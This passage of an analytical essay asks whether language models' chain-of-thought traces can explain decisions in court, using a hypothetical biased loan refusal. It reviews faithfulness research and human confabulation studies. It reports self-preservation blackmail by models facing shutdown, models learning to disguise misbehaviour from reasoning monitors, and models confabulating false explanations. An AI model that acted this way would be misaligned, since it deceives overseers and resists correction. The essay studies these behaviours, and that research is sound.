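Businesses also use models to compare texts and explain which is better. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had one model write two paraphrases of the same summary, then asked five small open-weight models to choose between them. They labelled one paraphrase as the work of a language model and the other as that of older software, swapped the labels, and compared the results with those for unlabelled versions. The texts never changed, so any change in the verdict or explanation came from the labels.

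The explanations changed considerably even when the verdict stayed the same. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations and 25–35% of Llama-3.1-8B's used language that fit the misleading labels, compared with 10% or less for the other three models. If an explanation changes while the texts and the verdict stay the same, it seems to depend on the label. But the label might also have changed how the model reached that verdict, in which case the new explanation could be accurate.

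The paper's main measure of how much the explanations changed may be unreliable. The paper reports distances of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By its own formula, distances that large mean that the numerical representations of the two explanations pointed in largely opposite directions, which would be strange for two short comments on the same pair of summaries. The paper also gives no confidence intervals.

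The graders had to give the verdict before the explanation, the same order Justin Fox's prompt required in the humanities grants case. The experiment is therefore better evidence about ChatGPT's one-line rationales than about a chain of thought that precedes the answer. Tapwal and colleagues also tried making the models quote evidence and finalize their notes before scoring. Under this procedure, the models changed 5–22% of their verdicts when the researchers corrected misleading labels, compared with 75–85% under the other procedures. Part of the improvement may come from the models declaring many more ties.

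### The argument that a chain of thought is not an explanation

Barez and colleagues combine findings like these into a general argument, which they first circulated in 2025. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation is faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the output.
2. Chains of thought often fail this standard in experiments.
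3. The failures partly result from how the networks work, so they will probably persist.
4. An unfaithful chain of thought can be as convincing as a faithful one.
5. A chain of thought is therefore not enough to explain an output unless someone verifies it by other means.

The first premise resembles the conditions for a causal explanation in court. It does not require a trace to describe every computation. Barez and colleagues also list logical soundness among the properties that a faithful explanation needs, though they concede that it is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. A court would do better to drop logical soundness, because a claimant hopes to find an accurate account of an irrational or unlawful decision.

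For the second premise, they cite omitted cues and cases in which the text and the computation visibly differ. A chain of thought may give a triangle's longest side as 16 and then use the correct value, 13, without noting the correction. In another case, researchers traced the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly relied on something like a memorised table of approximate sums, but when asked how it did the sum, it described carrying digits. This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers looked inside the network, but the model gave its explanation after the fact, and the task was simple addition.

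The third premise is the least secure. A network computes along many routes at once, but a text can follow only one at a time, so a trace can leave out factors that mattered. An incomplete trace can still identify the main cause correctly, though, and much of the evidence about these parallel routes comes from small models. Training also affects what traces report. In one comparison that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned cues that influenced its answers 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, did so only 7% of the time. Training can also make traces less reliable. When developers penalised models for reasoning that revealed misbehaviour, the models learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to misbehave.

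The conclusion holds even if the third premise is weakened, because it claims only that a trace needs checking. Many researchers don't check. Barez and colleagues used a model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that 217 relied on the text as an account of the model's computation. Only 13 of the papers were on law and finance, and 3 of those did so, but this sample is too small to say much about the field.

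### Whether cue experiments are a fair test

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an omission may show only that a trace is incomplete, since any readable account of a large computation has to leave things out. They also report that a cue can affect the answer through the chain of thought even when the chain of thought doesn't name it. In the same way, the postcode might lead a model to write "a short trading history" instead of "a promising start".

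They ran each question 128 times to separate incompleteness from unfaithfulness. If n runs follow the cue and c of those mention it, the chance that at least one of k runs chosen at random from the n mentions it is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. For one small Google model and the professor cue, this chance reached nearly 90% with 16 runs. They infer that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

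That inference is doubtful, because the chance of at least one mention rises with k whenever any run mentions the cue. A model that mentioned it in only 13% of runs would have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. The software that checked for mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it missed most of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their other tests on traces that contained no words from the cue and reached the same conclusions. Even so, their distinction between incomplete and unfaithful traces is little help to the lender, whose file contains one run. If the postcode caused the refusal, an incomplete trace omits it just as an unfaithful one does.

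A more serious objection is that a cue can sway an answer with very little processing. If the prompt contains the supposed answer, the network can copy it without any written working, so a trace that omits the cue is weak evidence about decisions that need many steps. In support, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that in 100 examples, adding a cue sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the answer, even where the model would have given that answer anyway. Cue experiments may therefore exaggerate how much traces leave out on tasks that require written reasoning.

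The objection is stronger for some traces than for others. If a credit decision required the model to combine several debts with different interest rates, the calculation would probably have to appear in the text. But a postcode can make a refusal slightly more likely on every pass without any calculation, much as a cue does, so the cue experiments are a reasonable guide to whether a trace would report the factor that the applicant is worried about.

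### What the missing postcode proves

How much an omission proves depends on how likely the model was to mention the factor if it mattered. Suppose a fact-finder starts with a 50% probability that the postcode was a cause of the refusal. Let d be the chance that the chain of thought would mention the postcode if it was a cause, and assume for simplicity that it would never mention the postcode otherwise. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the postcode, the fact-finder should lower the probability that it was a cause to (1 − d)/(2 − d).

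| Mention rate (d) | Where a rate like this occurred | Probability that the postcode was a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in Chen's experiments | 43% |
| 40% | Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest in Young's | 38% |
| 70% | The average in Young's | 23% |
| 90% | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest in Young's | 9% |

If a model acknowledges only 25% of the factors that influence it, a trace's omission of the postcode is barely evidence that the postcode didn't matter, whereas at 90% it would be substantial evidence for the lender. The lender's expert would therefore like to cite a high rate, but none of these rates comes from postcodes on loan forms, and a model's rate can vary widely between factors. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged 84.9% of cues overall but only 16.7% of those about its own supposed earlier answer. The rate for a postcode could be lower still if a developer has trained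 the model not to write anything that sounds discriminatory.

If the chain of thought doesn't mention the postcode, that is weak evidence that the postcode played no part, unless the lender can show how often its model mentions a postcode that has affected the result. But the applicant can't win on that weakness alone, because she has the burden of proof and the omission isn't evidence that the postcode did play a part.

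## Whether the written reasoning does causal work

The lender has another argument, which does not depend on what the chain of thought leaves out. The model worked through the application in writing and the writing ended in a refusal, so the lender claims that the writing produced the refusal. The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the naive version of this idea as a diagram with one arrow from the question to the chain of thought and another from the chain of thought to the answer. Cue experiments show that the diagram is incomplete, because a cue can change the answer without appearing in the text. They reveal much less about whether the chain of thought affects the answer, which researchers test by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

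### Cutting and corrupting the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran the experiments that much later work builds on. Their Anthropic model is long obsolete and was not a reasoning model. It wrote 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tests, and most chains were only three to six sentences long. The researchers then altered the chains in four ways:

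- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer at once. If the answer is already the same as before, the missing sentences probably did no work.
- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, and let the original model continue from there.
- They reworded the beginning of the chain, in case the exact phrasing carried information that a human reader would miss.
- They replaced the whole chain with rows of dots, in case the model benefited only from the extra passes through the network.

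Rewording hardly affected accuracy, and dots did not improve it. The benefit of the chain of thought therefore seemed to come from its content. How much the model relied on that content varied enormously between tests:

| Test | Accuracy without and with a chain of thought | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28%, 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 42%, 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
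| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68%, 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science | 96%, 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An effect of 0 means the alteration never changed the answer. On the school science questions, the chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% for algebra.

One algebra problem asked what share of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model continued from the changed number, calculated 6%, and chose 4.67%, so the written number clearly influenced its answer. The paper describes 4.67% as the closest option to 6%, but the correct answer, 7.2%, is slightly closer.

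On the logic questions, writing out the reasoning barely improved the model's accuracy, yet the model relied on the text more than in any other test except algebra. A chain of thought can therefore change a model's answers without making them more accurate. So a lender can't prove that its model's written reasoning had no influence by showing that the model judges applications equally well without it.

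Later researchers often measure probabilities instead of counting changed answers. *LIFT* (2025) gives this formula for the effect of cutting a trace just before step i:

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁ … rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

Here q is the question, r₁ to rₙ are the steps of the trace, and a is the answer. If the model gives a refusal a probability of 0.9 after the whole trace but 0.3 after the first four sentences, the score for cutting the trace before the fifth sentence is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. A score near zero would mean that the refusal was about as likely after the first four sentences as after the whole trace.

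### Inserting reasoning that the model did not write

Other experiments add text to the model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Albert Einstein normally appeared in over 99% of answers to that question. The researchers then began the model's chain of thought with a sentence of their own and let the model continue. Some of these sentences gave a mild reason for leaving Einstein out, for example that political propaganda had used his name. Others gave an absurd reason, that he was human and "I hate human".

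Across 50 such questions and 45,000 answers, the expected item became far less common:

| Model | Expected item present, normal run | After an absurd reason | After a mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

Text in the chain of thought can therefore change answers on a large scale. But the inserted sentence was close to an order, since it stated that the model must avoid a named item. The experiment is good evidence that these models follow such text, but weaker evidence that the reasoning they write unprompted, which is usually less blunt, affects their answers as much.

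Hao and colleagues also asked the models why they had left the item out. When the reason was absurd, the models acknowledged it in 1% to 18% of cases, depending on the model. Otherwise they gave respectable explanations, such as a wish for diversity among scientific fields. When the reason was mild, acknowledgment ranged from 14% of cases for Qwen3-8B to 71% for Qwen3-235B.

Some of these rates may be too low. The researchers report 30,000 follow-up questions, which matches the total number of answers with an inserted reason, including those that still contained the item. An answer that includes Einstein has no omission to explain. If DeepSeek-R1 never acknowledged a reason in such cases, its rate after a mild reason would rise from 35% to about 63% when only the lists that omitted the item are counted. The rates after an absurd reason would still be low. The result is discouraging for the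 lender's manager who asks the model afterwards why it refused the loan, because in the experiment the true cause was in the model's own chain of thought and the explanation usually left it out.

#### When reversing a step changes nothing

Barez and colleagues propose that an assertion in the reasoning is irrelevant if someone can replace it with its opposite and still get the same answer. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tried roughly this with an agent based on GPT-4o. He reversed the first step of the reasoning and let the agent write the rest. Another model judged the final answer to be essentially the same as the original in 92% of general-knowledge cases, 96% of science cases and 20% of mathematics cases. In one example, the agent had to start from the premise that humans do not cause global warming and still gave almost exactly its original answer.

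Khanzadeh calls this "reasoning theater" and concludes that the agent's existing knowledge determined the answer, but the experiment does not establish that. The agent wrote new text after the reversed step, and he observes that it often identified the contradiction there and returned to the usual view. In those cases the correction was part of the trace and may well have caused the final answer. His figures also need caution, because he describes a set of 500 queries but later discusses only 30 traces, and 30 traces divided among three subjects could not produce those percentages.

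Still, the difference between the subjects fits Lanham's results. A model can recall a fact it has learned whatever the first sentence of its reasoning asserts, but it can't so easily recover the correct sum after somebody has changed one of the numbers. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) measures recovery directly. It inserts an unhelpful thought, leaves the chain of thought open, and compares the model's performance with and without the insertion.

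### Letting the model write the alternative

Cutting a chain of thought short can give a misleading result, because an early sentence may matter only through what it leads the model to write later. Inserting a sentence can also mislead, because the model might never have written it and may ignore it for that reason. Resampling deals with both problems. The tester keeps the chain of thought up to a chosen sentence, deletes the rest, and has the model write many new continuations.

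Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used 100 continuations for each sentence. They compared the answers when the model kept a sentence with the answers when it wrote something of a different meaning in its place. If P(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a without the sentence, and Q(a) is the share with it, the sentence's importance is:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a))

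The sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose the lender's model refuses in 80% of the continuations that keep the sentence "fourteen months is a short trading history" and in 50% of those that replace it. The sentence's importance is then 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. It would be 0 if the refusal rate were the same either way.

The researchers examined 20 chains of thought on ten hard mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first headed towards the wrong answer, 20, because each of the five base-16 digits takes up to four binary digits. In sentence 13 it began to convert the number to decimal, which led it to the correct answer, 19. Resampling identified sentence 13 as the turning point. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not, because the model had not yet done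 the calculation that the sentence started.

Across all 20 chains, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence. Individual calculations had less, often because the plan already determined them. Bogdan and colleagues call the influential sentences thought anchors. They acknowledge that their method does not fully handle cases where any one of several sentences would have been enough on its own, as in the example of the match and the lightning.

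#### Motives that made almost no difference

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, applied resampling to decisions. In one scenario, a model works as an e-mail assistant at a fictional company and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Models sometimes respond by blackmailing him, and their chains of thought can include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

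The self-preservation sentence, which a prosecutor would probably read to the jury first, had almost no effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail. The researchers took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four models. They removed the self-preservation sentences and resampled until the idea did not return later in the text, which usually took between one and four attempts. The importance of these sentences was about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no decision that starts at even odds, this is a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more.

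Macar and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out self-preservation as a cause, since it could operate in the activations without appearing in the text. But their experiment weakens any argument that relies on a damning sentence in the trace. If the loan applicant found the words "this district is a poor risk" in the chain of thought, she could not assume that they caused the refusal. The lender could not assume that its paragraph about trading history caused it either.

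The researchers also compared handwritten sentences with ones the model could have produced at that point. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning taken from the model's own continuations changed it much more, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. Hao's handwritten sentences had very large effects, perhaps because they came at the start and specified what the answer should leave out. Suppose an expert types a new sentence into the loan trace, sees no change and testifies that the reasoning is irrelevant. The expert may have shown only that sentences unlike the model's own don't affect its decision.

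#### A test on criminal cases

JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz repeated some of this work on legal reasoning in a five-day project for a training course. They had a model generate 92 fictional criminal cases and asked reasoning models for a verdict of guilty or innocent. They resampled the 18 cases in which the verdict varied most from run to run. The most influential sentences usually recalled facts of the case, and planning sentences mattered less than they had in mathematics.

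They also interrupted a smaller model after each sentence of its chain of thought and measured which verdict it favoured. In a case about 47 grams of cocaine, the model moved sharply towards guilty after a sentence about the quantity and the drug paraphernalia. It moved back after the next sentence, which gave the defendant's innocent explanation for the scales and bags. In some cases the favoured verdict changed late in the reasoning. JeaniceK and colleagues take this as a sign that the models sometimes deliberate rather than only defending a verdict chosen at the start.

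That is plausible for these cases, but in both studies the outcome was in doubt, which is when a sentence can most easily change it. The legal project resampled cases in which the model was undecided, and Bogdan's team chose problems that its model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. If the lender's model would refuse the repair business on every run, perhaps no single sentence would make a difference, and the results from close cases would exaggerate how much its written reasoning matters.

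### How an unmentioned factor works through the text

Macar and colleagues also investigated how a cue can change an answer when the chain of thought doesn't mention it. They found 40 exam questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a small DeepSeek model at least ten percentage points more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the professor. They then gave the model the same question without the professor's opinion, along with the first few sentences of that chain, and had the model continue from there.

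Macar and colleagues found that the more of the chain they supplied, the more often the model chose the professor's answer, even though the prompt no longer mentioned the professor. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The cue had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back over a step. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second look, appeared 30% less often when the cue was present. The researchers call this nudged reasoning and regard it as a real but biased process, rather than a justification invented after the model has fixed on an answer.

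This fits Zaman and Srivastava's view that such traces are often incomplete but not unfaithful. They found that many chains of thought that omitted an influential cue passed other tests of faithfulness, and in some models more than half did.

The closest experiment to the loan case concerns job applications. Macar and colleagues gave a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, eight versions of a hiring prompt for an IT job that differed only in the candidate's name, which suggested a Black or white man or woman. The model wrote 500 chains of thought for each version. Some sentences, such as those describing the candidate as overqualified, weighed strongly against an interview. The name partly determined which sentences the model wrote, and the differences tended to match the bias in its decisions.

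On average, the sentences in the text accounted statistically for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men. A name could therefore have affected the decision by leading the model to reason that the candidate was overqualified, just as a postcode might lead a model to write "a short trading history" instead of "a promising start". The figure is an estimate from a regression on the text, not from resampling. The effect was statistically significant for five of the eight prompts, and the researchers had chosen prompts on which the model wavered. Any sentences that merely stated the decision would also inflate the share.

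### Reasoning that the task requires

The network has a fixed number of layers, so the model can complete only a limited number of consecutive steps before producing each token. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them to produce later tokens. When the model combines several debts, for example, the figures it writes down are probably part of how it reaches the result.

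By contrast, a model can classify fourteen months as a short time, or a postcode as part of a poor district, in a single pass. It may therefore have given the same answer without writing any text about it. Written reasoning is better evidence of a cause when the task requires it, because if the model cannot reach the answer without the text, some part of the text must help cause the answer.

Several experiments support the distinction. Lanham and colleagues tested models of different sizes on addition problems and found that the answer was more often the same with and without written working when the model was larger or the problem easier. Khanzadeh's reversals had the most effect in mathematics. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that errors in the reasoning changed the final answer much more often when models worked through separate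 sub-questions than when they used an ordinary chain of thought.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* applies the distinction to cue experiments, where the hidden reasoning is simple enough for the model to do in one pass. METR, which evaluates AI models, pursued this point in 2025 with clues that took work to decode. It concluded that chains of thought can be highly informative even when they fail the usual test of faithfulness.

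Emmons and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that models struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor when they need that reasoning to complete the task. Macar and colleagues cite the paper in support of their own approach. Emmons's team made harmful tasks harder, so that the models had to reason in writing, and found that the models could conceal their intentions only with considerable help. This is encouraging for people who monitor models for misconduct that needs planning, such as a complex fraud. It helps the loan applicant much less, because a model can make a biased decision without planning to. Emmons and colleagues mention audits for bias as an area where a chain of thought may be only a rationalisation.

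A tester can check whether the chain of thought is necessary by having the model answer without it. If the model can no longer do the task, the text was necessary. If it refuses the loan just as often, the text was unnecessary, but it might still have influenced the original refusal, just as someone who can add two prices in their head may still rely on a written total.

### Looking inside the network

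All these methods change only the text, without examining activity inside the network. Researchers can study that activity, known as activations, with attribution graphs. They build a more readable substitute for parts of the network from components called features, each of which responds to something recognisable, such as a particular number or topic. They then trace which features raised or lowered others as the model processed one prompt, and can check the result by suppressing a feature and seeing what changes.

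In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on a trigonometry problem whose prompt suggested that the answer was 4. According to Barez and colleagues, the model wrote a derivation of several steps in which it obtained 0.8 and then used that to get 4. The graph showed that the model had actually started from the suggested 4 and worked backwards to find an intermediate value that would lead to it.

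Someone who read only the derivation could not have seen this. The value 0.8 comes before the answer on the page, and changing it might well have changed the answer. A researcher who edited the value could therefore have concluded, correctly, that it affected the answer, and still have missed that the suggestion produced the value.

Probes, which are small programs that learn to predict something about a model from its activations, require less computation. JeaniceK and colleagues trained probes to predict which verdict the model would give if interrupted, and the best type got the direction right for up to 95% of sentences in new legal cases. Most other types did much worse, and results on other kinds of judgment were mixed to poor. The team also mentions a separate study that used probes to predict a model's final answer before it had written any reasoning. Such a prediction suggests that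 the model already favored one answer, but it does not prove that the written reasoning made no difference, since the prediction can be wrong and the model can still settle on a different answer.

Researchers can also alter a model's activations. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), the researchers asked six reasoning models for a haiku on one topic while implanting another topic in their activations. They scored the topic the model reported separately from the topic of the haiku, because a model can report the true request correctly and still write about the implanted topic. As the title indicates, the models made up justifications for the false request. The experiment has an advantage over most tests of explanations because the researchers knew what they had put into the network.

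Hao and colleagues also found that when the models wrote false explanations for leaving out Einstein, activations rose along directions in the network that the researchers associate with flattery and deception. This is far from proof that a model intended to deceive anyone. Researchers label a direction based on the examples they used to find it, and it may also respond to other things those examples have in common.

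None of these tools is ready to settle a lawsuit. They require access to the model's activations, which an outside expert can have for an open-weight model but not for one run on the provider's own servers. Attribution graphs describe a simplified substitute for the network, take expert judgment to interpret, and often give no clear picture of how the model handles even a short prompt. A chain of thought thousands of tokens long involves thousands of passes through the network. For now, these tools are mainly useful for demonstrating particular ways a convincing trace can be wrong.

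### Why results from one model may not hold for the next

Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect a given property of the model's behaviour. It differs from faithfulness, because a trace can contain evidence of something it doesn't state. In Macar's experiment, nobody could learn about the professor from any one of the selected chains of thought, but a reader who compared many of them might have noticed that "Wait" had become rarer and suspected that something was influencing the model. Monitorability also depends on the property. A trace might reliably reveal arithmetic mistakes but almost never reveal the influence of a name.

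Training can reduce the effect of the written reasoning on a model's decision. Lanham and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a model whose answers are rated by people during training may learn to disguise reasoning the raters dislike, or to compress its reasoning if they prefer shorter text. In the later experiments that penalised suspicious reasoning, models did learn to disguise it. A well-meaning developer could cause the same problem by rewarding a lending model for never discussing neighbourhoods.

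Reasoning can also move out of the text and into the activations. A more capable network can do more in each pass, so it may not need written working for a task that once required it. On seven of Lanham's eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its weights) changed its answer after a chain of thought more often than one with 175 billion. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examines whether this pattern holds for other families of models and raises the main objection, that the measure may partly reflect a model's accuracy. A model that already gets nearly every question right has few answers left for its reasoning to change. Some experimental designs feed activations back into the network in place of tokens, which leaves no text to read for those steps.

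OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in its GPT-6 Astra model. A test of the lender's model may therefore be a poor guide to a later version with the same product name.

### Which parts of the loan trace probably did some work

The sentences in the several-paragraph chain of thought in the lender's file may not all have contributed to the refusal. Any long calculation of the firm's debts probably did, because the model would have struggled to do it without writing it out. An error in that calculation would be good evidence of why the model refused the loan, especially if correcting the figure led the model to approve it.

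The last sentence, which concludes that the lender should refuse, agrees most closely with the decision but probably influenced it least. Macar and colleagues found that when a model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it answered no 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had very little effect because the earlier text had already determined the outcome.

The paragraph on trading history falls somewhere between the two. Its presence in the file proves little, because the model could have registered the fourteen months without writing about them. The lender's case would be much stronger if the model often approved the loan after replacing that paragraph with alternatives it wrote itself. It would be stronger still if the model wrote the paragraph equally often when the form had a different postcode.

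## Whether people's explanations are any better

A human loan officer could refuse the repair business because of its postcode, sincerely believe that the short trading history was the reason, and say so in court. Judges and juries listen to people explain their own decisions every day. The lender's lawyer might therefore ask why a model's reasoning trace should face a harder test. The parity argument, as this is usually known, goes as follows:

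1. People often misreport why they acted.
2. Courts accept their explanations all the same.
3. A trace is no worse than a person's explanation in any way that should matter to a court.
4. Courts should therefore accept a trace on the same terms.

In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, Slosser and Olsen (2025) defend a related argument, the "universal inscrutability argument". Nobody knows in mechanical detail how a brain or a language model reaches a legal decision, so on this view the law should demand no more explanation from a model than it already does from officials.

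### What people know about their own reasons

The classic evidence for the first premise is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon", which was meant to make them think of Tide when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the word pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had given those answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all could remember them. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

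The lower bound for refusal rates applies here too. The cue was a but-for cause for at least half of the cued students who gave the expected answer, but nobody can tell which ones, so a student who attributed his answer to his mother's detergent may have been right.

In another study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect. Students read a passage from a novel, either with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. Of those who read the description, 86% said it had increased the emotional impact, but both groups reported the same impact.

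Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the study most like a loan decision. Participants read a long file about a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers had varied five details in it, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants judged her on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected each judgment. Separate observers, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their judgments. In the table, a correlation of 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

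| Judgment | Participants' reports and the real effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The observers' guesses resembled the participants' reports whether or not the reports were accurate. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on shared ideas about what usually causes what. For judgments of intelligence, those ideas happened to be right. A loan officer with ordinary ideas about credit would likewise cite a short trading history, even if the real cause was the applicant's postcode.

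These results have weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions about which details would matter were just as poor. Each correlation in the table seems to rest on only five pairs of averages, one for each detail, and averages can't show whether the participant who minded the coffee most also reported minding it. Critics objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the crisis-centre data found evidence that people had some access to their reasons.

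The timing of the reports matters more for the parity argument. The participants answered questions seconds or minutes after making a judgment, and Nisbett and Wilson don't claim that people interrupted midway could never report accurately. Other psychologists have since argued that what people say aloud while working on a problem is useful evidence. A chain of thought is more like thinking aloud than like a later interview. The studies Nisbett and Wilson discuss are therefore a closer match for the explanation a model gives when the lender's manager asks it afterwards why it refused.

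### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could show errors only by comparing groups. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to show them in individuals. An experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs. On three of them, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, and asked why they had chosen it.

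People noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even when counting those who mentioned it in interviews afterwards. Independent raters found their reasons for switched faces just as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for faces they had actually chosen. Some participants cited a feature that only the switched face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as her smile, while looking at a photo of a solemn face.

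The participants might have noticed the switch and been too polite to object. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the later interviews ruled this out, though he was judging his own experiment. In a later version, people often remembered the switched picture as their own choice. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite mistake, in which people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action.

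Choice blindness, as the researchers call the effect, shows that people can give sincere and fluent reasons for a decision they never made, but not that their reasons for real decisions are usually false. Johansson and colleagues mention the suspicion that invented reasons are the norm, but call it a radical reading. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) remark in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, but that no experimental programme had continued its work.

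The first premise therefore holds for quick judgments with little at stake. No one knows how often loan officers are wrong about why they refused a loan after careful thought, and none of these experiments gives a figure for people that can fairly be compared with how often models mention the cues that influenced them.

### What courts do with stated reasons

The second premise is true only in a weak sense. Courts let people testify about their reasons, but the fact-finder can disbelieve that testimony, and whole areas of law exist to test whether a stated reason is adequate or genuine.

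#### The reasons an agency gave at the time

American courts reviewing a government agency's decision hold the agency to the reasons it gave when it acted. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought shares in it while the Commission, which regulates the stock market, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission found no fraud, but it approved a plan that gave other holders of the same shares stock in the new company and gave the managers only what they had paid, plus 4% interest.

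The Commission said it was applying principles that courts had established, but the Supreme Court found that no such principle forbade the purchases. The Commission then argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule. That might have been a good reason, but the Commission had not relied on it when it made the order, so the Court would not uphold the order on that basis.

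Courts generally cannot uphold an agency's decision for a reason the agency didn't give, but this rule is unusual. An appeal court upholds a lower court's correct result even if the lower court gave the wrong reason, and Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. The Supreme Court explained in *Chenery* that Congress had entrusted some policy judgments to the agency alone. A judge who supplied a better reason would be making the agency's decision for it.

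A court applying the *Chenery* rule does not examine what caused the decision. After the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back, the Commission rewrote its reasons and reached the same result, which the Court upheld in 1947. A stored chain of thought would fit the rule's timing requirement well, because the model writes it before the answer and not for the lawsuit. But a trace that omitted the real cause could also satisfy the rule if its reasons supported the decision and the agency had adopted them.

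#### The census question

Courts occasionally ask whether an agency's stated reason was genuine. In 2018 the Secretary of Commerce decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that this reason "seems to have been contrived".

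A court ordinarily looks only at the agency's explanation and the official record, and it can't reject a stated reason just because officials also had unstated ones. In this case the record grew to include more than 12,000 pages of internal material. The Secretary had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". Commerce officials tried to get a request from two other government offices before the Secretary approached the Attorney General. Commerce staff then contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter of request.

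The Court sent the decision back to the department without ruling that the question itself was unlawful. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two colleagues, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason. He warned that opponents can easily make accusations of pretext. The majority agreed that such cases should be rare.

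Read alone, the Secretary's memo seemed as reasonable as the loan trace. The judges could see the problem with his stated reason only because they had e-mails and drafts from before he wrote the memo. The lender's system prompt and internal messages might similarly reveal the lender's own motives, but not how the model arrived at its paragraph about trading history.

#### A model's reasoning as the agency's reasons

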